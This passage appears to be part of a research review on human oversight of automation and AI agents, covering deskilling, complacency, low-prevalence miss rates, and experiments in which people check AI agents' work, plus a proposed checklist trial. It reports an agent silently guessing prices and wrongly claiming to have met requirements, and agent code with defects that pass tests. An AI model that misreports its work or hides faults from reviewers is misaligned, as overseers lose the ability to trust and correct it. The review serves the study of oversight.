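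The experienced pilots of Flight 255 forgot a routine check that required no special insight. An organisation that left such checks to its reviewers' discretion would risk similar omissions, and the reviewers' skill at handling unusual failures would not make up for them. The airline already had a checklist that included this check, however, so putting a check in writing does not guarantee that anyone will do it.

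Two accidents are too few to show which kind of failure is more common or whether improvisation usually works. The survival of everyone on Flight 1549 is also a poor measure of the crew's judgement. The NTSB credited their decisions and teamwork, but also the rafts, which the aircraft was not required to carry, and the nearby rescuers. It attributed the success of the landing mostly to "a series of fortuitous circumstances". An equally good decision over open sea in winter might have ended in many deaths.

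People also remember successful improvisation more readily than failed improvisation. If a crew departs from a checklist and everyone lives, people credit its judgement, but if people die, investigators may record a failure to follow procedure, and few would think of it as improvisation. Suppose, with invented figures, that crews improvise 100 times and succeed in 40. If half of the successes become known as improvisation, but only a tenth of the failures do, people will hear of 20 successes and six failures. They would conclude that improvisation works 77 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 40. To find the true figure, an airline would have to count every departure from a checklist, including the many that made no difference. It would also have to compare the results with those of crews who followed the checklist in similar circumstances.

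## Attention and skill among people who supervise automation

Nuclear operators and airline pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators because they seldom face them at work. In normal operation, automatic systems do much of the controlling while people monitor them. A reviewer who approves an AI agent's scripts does similar work, since most scripts need only her approval. Psychologists have measured how such work affects attention within an hour or two, and researchers in medicine and aviation have looked for effects on skill over months or years. The studies of skill are the closest evidence on whether fixed protocols weaken judgement by reducing practice, but they concern exposure to automation, not the strictness of a review protocol.

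### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers who distrust operators end up depending on them for the hardest work. Designers automate everything they can and leave the rest to operators, who must watch the automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong. But automation has taken away the everyday work that kept operators in practice.

Manual skill fades without use. Experienced operators move a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while beginners overshoot and have to correct. After a long period of only monitoring, experienced operators may perform like beginners. They will also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Operators usually take over because something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual despite being out of practice.

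People also forget knowledge they rarely use. Bainbridge thought that people develop a working knowledge of a process only by using it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching cannot replace practice. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation of operators would not have.

Operators who control a plant by hand keep a mental picture of its current state. Some came to the control room up to half an hour before their shift to build this picture. A person who has to take over suddenly must make decisions without it. A reviewer is in the same position when she receives a permission prompt in the middle of a task she has not been following.

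Bainbridge argued that procedures cannot cover every possibility, so operators have to fill the gaps. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then count on them for intelligence. She also held that operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than those who work out the steps themselves, and get no practice in thinking. If so, a checklist could deprive a reviewer of practice in much the same way. Bainbridge did not support these arguments with measurements.

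She also doubted that paperwork kept people alert. Plants commonly made operators write readings in a log, but people can copy a number without noticing what it is. A reviewer can tick "a backup from the last 24 hours exists" in the same way.

### Machines that perform steadily

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether people check a machine less when its performance never changes. Forty people took part in two experiments, with four 30-minute sessions on a computer flight simulation. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

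After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. Some of the constant routines were consistently poor, so a good record may not be the only thing that makes people stop checking.

The difference disappeared when people only had to monitor, and they detected failures very efficiently however reliable the routine was. This suggests that complacency comes from dividing attention between tasks rather than from a general loss of alertness. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reached the same view in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of later studies. They found complacency in both experts and novices when manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention.

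A reviewer who answers permission prompts while writing her own code is therefore at greater risk than one who only reviews. The effect of a checklist is harder to predict. Filling in five items is a manual task and may draw attention away from reading the script. But if one item is to read what the script writes to each field, the reading becomes part of that task. The 1993 experiments did not include a checklist, and two hours in a simulation cannot show the effects of a year of reviewing.

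### Faults that rarely appear

Even a reviewer with no other work will miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. When the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search images for targets, they missed 7 per cent of targets if half the images contained one and 30 per cent if only 1 per cent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that researchers have since found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Targets can be even rarer in real searches. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts breast cancer at three or four cases per 1,000 women screened in North America.

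These searches resemble script review in that a scan or a bag stays on the screen until the searcher moves on, as a permission prompt does. In older research on vigilance, which Bainbridge relied on, people watched for brief signals and missed them if they looked away. People miss rare targets even when they can look for as long as they like.

Searchers may miss rare targets for at least two reasons. They may stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) favour this explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, after testing 60 people on searches in which targets appeared 10 or 50 per cent of the time. Searchers may also come to expect nothing and need stronger evidence before they report a target, which is closer to the confidence route.

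Attempts to fix the problem support the second explanation. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe's group tried, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was adding occasional bursts of trials in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right. But false alarms also rose. Both changes would be expected if the bursts made people readier to say "yes", but more careful looking alone would not explain the extra false alarms.

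If an organisation plants a burst of faults in the scripts under review and gives reviewers feedback, the reviewers may catch more real faults for a while, but they will probably refuse more harmless scripts too. Slowing reviewers down or adding a second reviewer may help less than managers hope.

The experiment most relevant to checklists is in *How did I miss that?*, where 12 people searched for specific targets and for categorical ones, meaning anything that belonged to a given category. The task was meant to imitate the work of a radiologist who looks for one condition but should also report anything else important. When the two kinds of target were equally common, people missed 9 per cent of the specific targets and 23 per cent of the categorical ones. When only a fifth of the targets were categorical, people missed 5 per cent of the specific targets and 37.5 per cent of the categorical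 ones. The gap closed when categorical targets were four times as common as specific ones.

The breadth and rarity of a target therefore both seem to matter. A checklist item such as "every delete command has a condition" resembles a specific target, while "anything else that looks wrong" resembles a categorical one. If the comparison holds, most of a reviewer's misses will fall under the broad item, especially if the faults it covers are rare. But nobody in the experiment was given the broad instruction alone, at least in these comparisons, so we cannot tell from the figures whether the specific targets caused the misses. The categorical targets were also not novel, since people knew which categories to look for.

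### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors judge one another partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began in late 2021 to use AI to mark suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the examination date determined whether the AI was on.

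The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors did both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

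The fall in adenoma detection is real, but its cause is uncertain. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose by 74 per cent, from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors may have hurried, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test for haste. They also did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred.

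The detection rate for examinations with AI is compatible with either explanation. It was 25.3 per cent, higher than the rate without AI in the same months but lower than the rate before AI arrived. A change in the patients would have lowered both later rates, but so would a loss of skill among the doctors that the AI only partly made up for.

The fall was also uneven. The rate fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which Budzyń and colleagues say could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That would explain the overall fall only if the four centres together had happened to have an unusually good autumn. Much of the fall came from the five female doctors, whose rate went from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. Among the 14 men it went from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change that could be due to chance.

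Lack of practice is a poor explanation for the decline. In the second period, the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, only about 18 per cent fewer than before. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and it would be surprising if they had lost a skill in three months while still using it about every other day. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. These are changes in attention or effort, and they might reverse quickly.

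Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation". If a machine reliably spots growths, a doctor may scan each image less closely and take more care to expose the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this harmless unless the machine is unavailable or wrong and nobody has kept up the skill of spotting growths unaided.

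In another letter on the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov point out that AI has improved the detection of adenomas but not clearly that of serrated polyps, which can also lead to cancer. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the screen when AI was on, and infer that doctors wait for its markings instead of searching. A polyp that the AI marks poorly is like a failure missing from a reviewer's checklist. The Polish detection rate left out one common type of serrated polyp, so the study cannot show whether doctors had become worse at finding that type. In their reply, Budzyń and two of his co-authors agreed that the effect might be larger for such polyps, and said that they had meant the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle them.

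### What happened when the AI was taken away

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after its removal. Across 5,013 examinations, they counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
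|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000 colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end of that interval corresponds to a fall in the detection rate from 28 to about 23 per cent. The Polish odds ratio was 0.69, just outside the interval, so the Norwegian results are evidence against a lasting loss of that size but do not rule out a smaller one.

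Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the doctors in their own study had stopped. The two results would be consistent if the effect wears off when people stop using AI. In that case, the Polish result would not be deskilling in the sense of a loss that continues after AI use ends.

Other explanations could also reconcile these results. AI did not help the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, and some doctors disliked its alerts, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the average of 17 months between the early and late phases, and their progress could have hidden some harm. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the doctors judged polyp size by eye. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues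 describe, detection without AI also held steady, but AI's effect is similarly hard to separate from ordinary learning.

Researchers who summarise this work as proof of deskilling therefore overstate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill in only one study, the Polish one, and called it an early signal.

### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

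Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer, and some of them rarely fly by hand. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 airline pilots to fly a simulated landing approach manually. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Both groups fly highly automated aircraft, which suggests that the gap comes from differences in practice. But the researchers did not assign pilots to their routes, so other differences between the pilots or their working lives could also explain it.

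In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) compared airline pilots' handling skills with their cognitive skills by having 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' aircraft control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Those who stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew did better at these tasks.

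The two results are compatible, since a pilot can fly less precisely than a colleague and still fly well enough. For reviewers, the difference between handling and thinking is more important, because review depends little on hand control and heavily on knowing what should happen next and noticing when a source of information is wrong. If those abilities fade sooner than hand control, a reviewer could still check conditions competently but lose track of what the whole script does. However, nobody had tested the 16 pilots before they began using automation, so some may never have been good at navigating without it.

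### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deskilling, the loss of a skill, from "never-skilling", the failure to develop one, and "mis-skilling", the acquisition of a flawed skill that passes for real learning. A new reviewer who concludes that a script is safe because all five boxes on a checklist are ticked would be an example of mis-skilling. These are definitions rather than findings, but they affect how studies need to be designed. Researchers can detect deskilling only by testing people who once had the skill. To detect never-skilling, they need a comparison with newcomers who learned in some other way.

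In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they did not know, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. Developers who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent on a later quiz taken without AI, while the others averaged 67 per cent. The assistant did not make developers significantly faster at the tasks.

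Shen and Tamkin assigned people at random, so their study is stronger evidence of causation than the Polish one. But it covered only one session and an immediate quiz, and the developers who used the assistant might have caught up with further use of the library. Some of them asked the assistant to explain ideas and did relatively well on the quiz, while some who handed over the work did badly. They chose their own approach, so the better scores may be due as much to differences between the developers as to how they used the assistant.

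*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at six endoscopists and reports better results in the later work of those who had trained with AI. With so few people and no random assignment, the difference could easily come from the individuals rather than their training. Still, neither this result nor the Norwegian one suggests that training with AI harmed the trainees.

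One possible reason is that the tools do different things. The colonoscopy AI marks a suspected growth while the trainee is looking at the same image, so it can teach the trainee what to look for. The trainee still has to steer the camera, judge the marking and remove the growth. A coding assistant can write the whole answer, which leaves the developer with nothing to attempt. In Ericsson's account of deliberate practice, skill improves through attempts followed by feedback. None of these studies compared the two kinds of help directly, so this explanation is a guess.

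### From automation to a protocol

None of the studies described here follows reviewers who use a fixed protocol over months. In the studies of colonoscopy, flying and programming, a machine takes over part of the work, but a reviewer with a checklist still does the checking herself. The skill loss found with machines therefore supports the idea that checklists weaken judgement by reducing practice only to the extent that a checklist removes the same kind of practice.

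A checklist may remove some of a reviewer's practice. In the case of the shop's database, item 2 requires the reviewer to examine every delete command, so she gets plenty of practice at that. But she relies on the list to know where to look. If working through it takes all her time, she no longer asks what the script is for, which fields it should touch or which other systems read them. Asking these questions is more like keeping track of an aircraft's position than controlling it, and Casner and colleagues found that pilots had more trouble keeping track of position.

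A protocol could also prevent some of the harm that automation does. A reviewer who would otherwise approve an agent's scripts without reading them gets practice if the protocol requires her to read each command.

To measure how a review protocol affects skill, researchers have to separate its effect from that of the AI agent. A database engineer who stops writing scripts because the agent writes them may forget how tables lock, whether or not she reviews with a checklist. An experiment could compare three groups of engineers. One would review the agent's scripts with a fixed checklist, another would review them without one, and the third would keep writing scripts by hand. If both groups of reviewers lost the same amount of skill relative to the third group, the agent would be the likelier cause. If the checklist group lost more than the other reviewers, the protocol would have added to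 the loss.

The colonoscopy studies show that an experiment should also control for workload and case difficulty. Every group should handle the same number of scripts and take its tests on the same archived set. Reviewers should be tested without the checklist while they still use it at work, and again some weeks after they stop. This would show whether any drop in performance is deskilling or only a temporary reliance on the list.

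## Experiments in which people review the work of AI agents

Researchers have only recently begun to measure how well people catch mistakes in an AI agent's work. Few of these experiments include a review protocol, and most are too short to show deskilling. They record what people choose to check when nobody tells them where to look. The case for discretion depends on reviewers choosing well.

### Checking an agent that browses the web

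For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent in the studies, Magentic-UI, browses websites, runs code and handles files. It records its plan and actions in a trace, with explanations, summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The agent had to put a pizza in an online basket, list a recipe site's tuna appetisers in a file, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding runs that ended because of technical problems or ran out of time, the participant and agent together got the pizza task wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the appetiser task in 5 of 10 and the aquarium task in 10 of 12.

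Most of the aquarium errors came from small guesses by the agent. In six attempts, it could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. Another saw that the agent was not using the official website and said "I'm just gonna trust it". The participants had no checklist to reassure them, so reviewers can notice a warning sign and dismiss it even without a checklist.

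The second study tested shorter ways of presenting the trace. Participants, eight of whom had been in the first study, judged finished answers with the help of one of these:

- a flowchart of the agent's main actions
- a short written justification, with phrases linked to screenshots (the "citation" design)
- a list of the task's requirements, each marked as met or not, and a list of the assumptions the agent had made (the "specification" design)

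| Design | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Mean time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

Each design had its own three tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the specification's lead. Participants also spent longer with the specification and went back to the full trace more often. When they accepted a wrong answer, the reason they gave most often was that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. But a reasonable plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step properly, and participants were least accurate on wrong answers when they used the flowchart, which showed the process most prominently.

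### A list that arrives already ticked

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. A green tick meant that the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant that it was unclear whether it had, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted the requirement. The researchers added these marks by hand but followed the agent's own account, so participants saw a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement.

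Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web freely and had about five minutes for each answer.

| | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Mean time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Mean confidence (1 to 7), all verdicts | 4.17 | 4.60 |
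| Mean confidence when they accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Mean confidence when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data. The difference in accuracy was 0.18 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.52 to 0.94). People caught errors faster with the new interface (−0.65), but the interval includes zero (−1.54 to 0.12). The rise in confidence when people missed an error was 0.85, and its interval only just excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88).

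Judging by the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the standard trace and the same number with the new interface. The small gain in overall accuracy therefore came entirely from two right answers that people rejected with the standard trace.

Confidence also became less informative. With the standard trace, people who accepted an answer were 1.4 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. With the new interface that gap disappeared, so sending low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer would no longer target the mistaken ones. This comparison rests on 11 missed errors in each condition and needs repeating. Medical students' confidence also rose when they had a list of diagnoses, but they remained more confident in their right answers than their wrong ones.

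The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence, but they cannot be sure, because the new interface also added highlights, links and the list of assumptions. On an ordinary checklist, a reviewer who has to tick "every delete command has a condition" must at least find the commands. When the agent ticks the item for her, she sees its claim repeated in a more reassuring form.

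When participants could choose what to check, they often checked the parts they could easily judge as right or wrong, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Many also redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. Some said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

### Faults that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python programming. Each person worked with a coding agent on six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another and code with a blatant defect for the third. The code with the blatant defect failed automated checks, and a comment exposed the problem, while the code with the silent defect passed the checks.

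The code had to pass automated checks before participants could hand it over, but the researchers warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. The checks therefore worked like a protocol with items missing. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The checks did not cover the silent defects, which were kinds of mistakes that programmers know well. In one task the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill, and in another it kept the first reading from a machine instead of the latest.

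Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39 per cent. The rate ranged from one in 12 on the hardest task to nine in 12 on the easiest, yet mean confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5 out of 5 on all six tasks. When participants failed to fix a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 about 80 per cent of the time.

The researchers traced how far each review got. In the billing task, rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the missing refunds, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A reviewer could expose the fault by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should add up to zero, or by reading the code. The 43 failures ended at these points:

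| Where the review stopped | Failures |
|---|---|
| Used only the required checks | 6 |
| Added general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that contained the fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 |

Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that participants "never produced" the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. This overstates their data, since participants produced it in 35 of the 71 tasks. In most of the failed reviews, though, the reviewer did not produce that evidence, usually because they ran checks that could not have revealed the fault.

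Whether a protocol would have helped depends on its items. "Run the supplied example" would have prompted a test that many reviewers ran anyway. A better item might be "for each requirement, try an input that would give the wrong result if the code ignored it". One participant did this unprompted and found the fault by testing whether the code treated capital and small letters alike, a requirement the supplied example did not test. The experiment did not include such an instruction, and the instruction would not lead a reviewer to a fault that breaks no stated requirement, such as the notes in the shop's delivery field.

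The experiment also cannot show whether seeing the checks pass made people careless. One participant said of the tests and checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct", but everybody had the checks, and a group without them might have missed just as many defects.

Programming skill seemed to help reviewers fix silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of them, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. This fits the view that reviewers need to understand the work itself, and that practice in delegating it is a poor substitute for that understanding.

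### Feeling careful, acting careful and catching the fault

Dissanayake and colleagues use their results to distinguish perceived, behavioural and effective oversight. Perceived oversight is how careful and successful people think they were. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do, such as running tests or rereading the requirements. Oversight is effective only if they find the fault and deal with it.

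Participants did something beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks with silent defects, but they fixed the fault in fewer than four tasks out of ten. A manager who audited the logs for signs of extra review could therefore have overestimated how often faults were fixed. Completed checklists have the same limitation, because they also record what reviewers did rather than whether it worked.

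People's ratings of their own thoroughness were a better sign of whether they had caught a defect than their confidence was. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed another, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they fixed the defect. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough. They also spent 10.8 minutes on average when they caught a defect and 5.8 when they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code, so the difference does not show that five more minutes of reading would have caught the missed defects.

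Participants fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions had performed. Participants ran extra checks about as often as before, but the checks were more often relevant. Their confidence hardly changed. They may have learned from the feedback where to look, as Kahneman and Klein would expect, though practice with the tasks could also explain the gain.

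### Answering before the AI does

In these studies, people saw the agent's work before they formed their own view. One remedy is to make reviewers commit to a judgement first. Designers call this kind of device a cognitive forcing function: it interrupts people and makes them think before they can continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, trace the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists served the same purpose. They credit Buçinca and colleagues (2021) with showing that such devices reduced overreliance, the acceptance of wrong AI suggestions, more than explanations did. People also tended to find the most effective designs frustrating.

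There is some evidence that seeing an AI's answer leads people to repeat its mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online made decisions about teaching. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion made the same mistake more often than people who saw none. Among those who saw only the AI's label, tutors were wrong on 66 per cent of the questions the AI got wrong and online recruits on 75.5 per cent, so expertise gave limited protection.

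Hiding the model's answer keeps it from influencing people, however, but also deprives them of its help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller increase could be chance. People who worked on parts of the question without seeing the model's answers did about as well as people with no help.

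After people commit to an answer, their confidence affects whether they keep it. In an exploratory analysis for *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered puzzles before seeing the AI's answers. When the two differed, the least confident people switched to the AI's answer 82 per cent of the time and the most confident 36 per cent. This pattern is good only if confident people are usually right, and confidence was a poor guide to correctness among the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*. Because everyone in the analysis answered first, it does not show how answering first affected their decisions.

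Other changes in timing or reflection have had little effect. *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which people predicted incomes and reoffending with an AI's help. Written analysis from a language model did not significantly change their accuracy or their reliance on the AI, whether it appeared in steps or all at once. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), asking people to reflect on their own confidence did not make them much better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, but having the AI ask them questions did.

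Ghosh and colleagues tested two kinds of question on 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify assumptions hidden in the plan, and another had to answer what-if questions about how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both and a fourth did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not add to mental effort, but accuracy was not significantly higher than without any questions. Asking both kinds of question seemed to help less or even do harm. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful than the questions about assumptions. An organisation could therefore choose the wrong checklist items if it relied on reviewers' preferences, and adding a second good item may not improve a checklist.

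A reviewer cannot easily write her own version of a long script before reading the agent's, but she could list beforehand which tables and fields a merge of duplicates should affect. If her list did not include delivery instructions, the agent's notes would contradict it. None of these experiments tested having reviewers write down their expectations first.

### Reliance built on earlier success

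A reviewer's scrutiny may also depend on how the agent has performed recently. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own research, in which AI systems that gave people direct answers instead of supporting their deliberation were associated with growing reliance. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors.

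Spatola's article gives no sample sizes or effects, so readers cannot judge how large the loss was. He also argues that time pressure, productivity targets and managers' approval make it rational to accept an output when the drawbacks of questioning it outweigh the apparent benefits. If he is right, replacing a checklist with discretion would change little in a workplace that rewards speed.

*Looks Fine to Me* includes a small test of how quickly scrutiny fades. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Across all positions, people fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure as after one. If the effect is real, an organisation that plants faults to keep reviewers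 alert would have to do so often.

### A trial of checklists against free review

There appears to be no published experiment that randomly assigns reviewers of AI work to use a checklist or review freely, then counts the faults they find that are not on the checklist. Ghosh and colleagues came close by assigning people to fixed questions or none, but their questions were general prompts, not a list of faults. Other researchers have already developed many of the methods such a trial would need.

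The participants should be engineers who can review an agent's scripts, assigned at random to one of these conditions:

1. Free review, with a written verdict and reasons.
2. The same task with a content checklist from the start.
3. A written verdict first, then the checklist, with a chance to change the verdict.

Everyone would get the same total time and the same instruction to report any fault, because simply telling people to look for faults can have a large effect. If both checklist groups caught fewer unlisted faults than the free reviewers, the list would be harmful regardless of when reviewers saw it. If only the second group caught fewer, an organisation could keep the list and show it later.

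*What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026), a paper on AI agents that do research, recommends pairing each planted fault with a clean control and choosing the faults independently of whoever designs the detector. In this experiment the checklist is the detector, so its writers should not know the planted faults. The organisers could prepare 40 scripts, each in a faulty and a clean version, and give every reviewer 20 faulty scripts and 20 clean ones, but never both versions of the same script. Of the 20 faults each reviewer sees, eight would be on the checklist, eight would be known to engineers but missing from the checklist, and four would be novel.

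The experiment should use two versions of the checklist, each listing the faults that the other omits, as in Kämmer and colleagues' experiment with medical students. Otherwise, reviewers might miss the unlisted faults because those faults are harder to find, rather than because the checklist omits them. Programmers' results varied from 8 to 75 per cent depending on the silent defect, a much larger difference than any checklist is likely to make.

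Novel faults are the hardest kind to find for these experiments. A separate team could take them from unpublished incidents in which an agent behaved in a way its engineers had not seen before. After the experiment, the organisers would ask each reviewer whether they had already seen a similar fault, and exclude the results of those who had.

A refusal should count as a catch only if the reviewer refuses for the right reason. In a study for *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), researchers looking for planted errors in an agent-written paper had to locate and explain each error, and the trial could copy that rule. The trial should also record what reviewers noticed separately from what they decided, because the two can differ widely. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct ratings, but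 rarely revised their own ratings.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that an average gain can hide rare failures. Researchers should therefore report separate results for faults on the checklist, faults not on it, and novel faults, along with how often reviewers reject scripts that have no faults.

The trial would need many more people than these experiments had. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

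(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent verdicts. For a fall from 40 to 30 per cent, the figures invented earlier for the shop's checklist, that comes to 353. Verdicts by the same person are not independent. If the correlation between them is 0.1, eight verdicts per person raise the requirement by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, to 600 verdicts, or 75 reviewers in each group. With only four novel faults per reviewer, the same calculation gives 115 per group, or 345 people in all.

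The true effect may well be smaller. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which 522 scientific peer reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors. It also cites a meta-analysis in which interventions aimed at reviewers improved review quality by only 0.20 standard deviations. If a checklist lowered the catch rate for unlisted faults from 40 to 35 per cent, the trial would need more than 300 reviewers in each group to detect the difference.

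Half of the scripts in this design contain a fault, which would keep reviewers more alert than they are at work. A second stage could test them in their jobs, where they would review a long run of sound scripts before a faulty one arrived. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes a similar test, in which an organisation discreetly adds deliberate mistakes to the help that an AI gives its staff. The organisers would have to make sure that a script with a planted fault could not run even if the reviewer approved it. If this stage continued for a year and included occasional tests in which nobody had the checklist, it could also begin to measure deskilling.

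## How people review AI agents in everyday work

Researchers studying everyday work don't know how many faults a reviewer could have caught, as they would in an experiment where the organisers plant the faults. They have to judge the quality of review from logs of what people approved, people's accounts of their own habits, public reports of damage, and close observation of a few teams. These records have gaps, but they cover real projects, real deadlines and long-term use.

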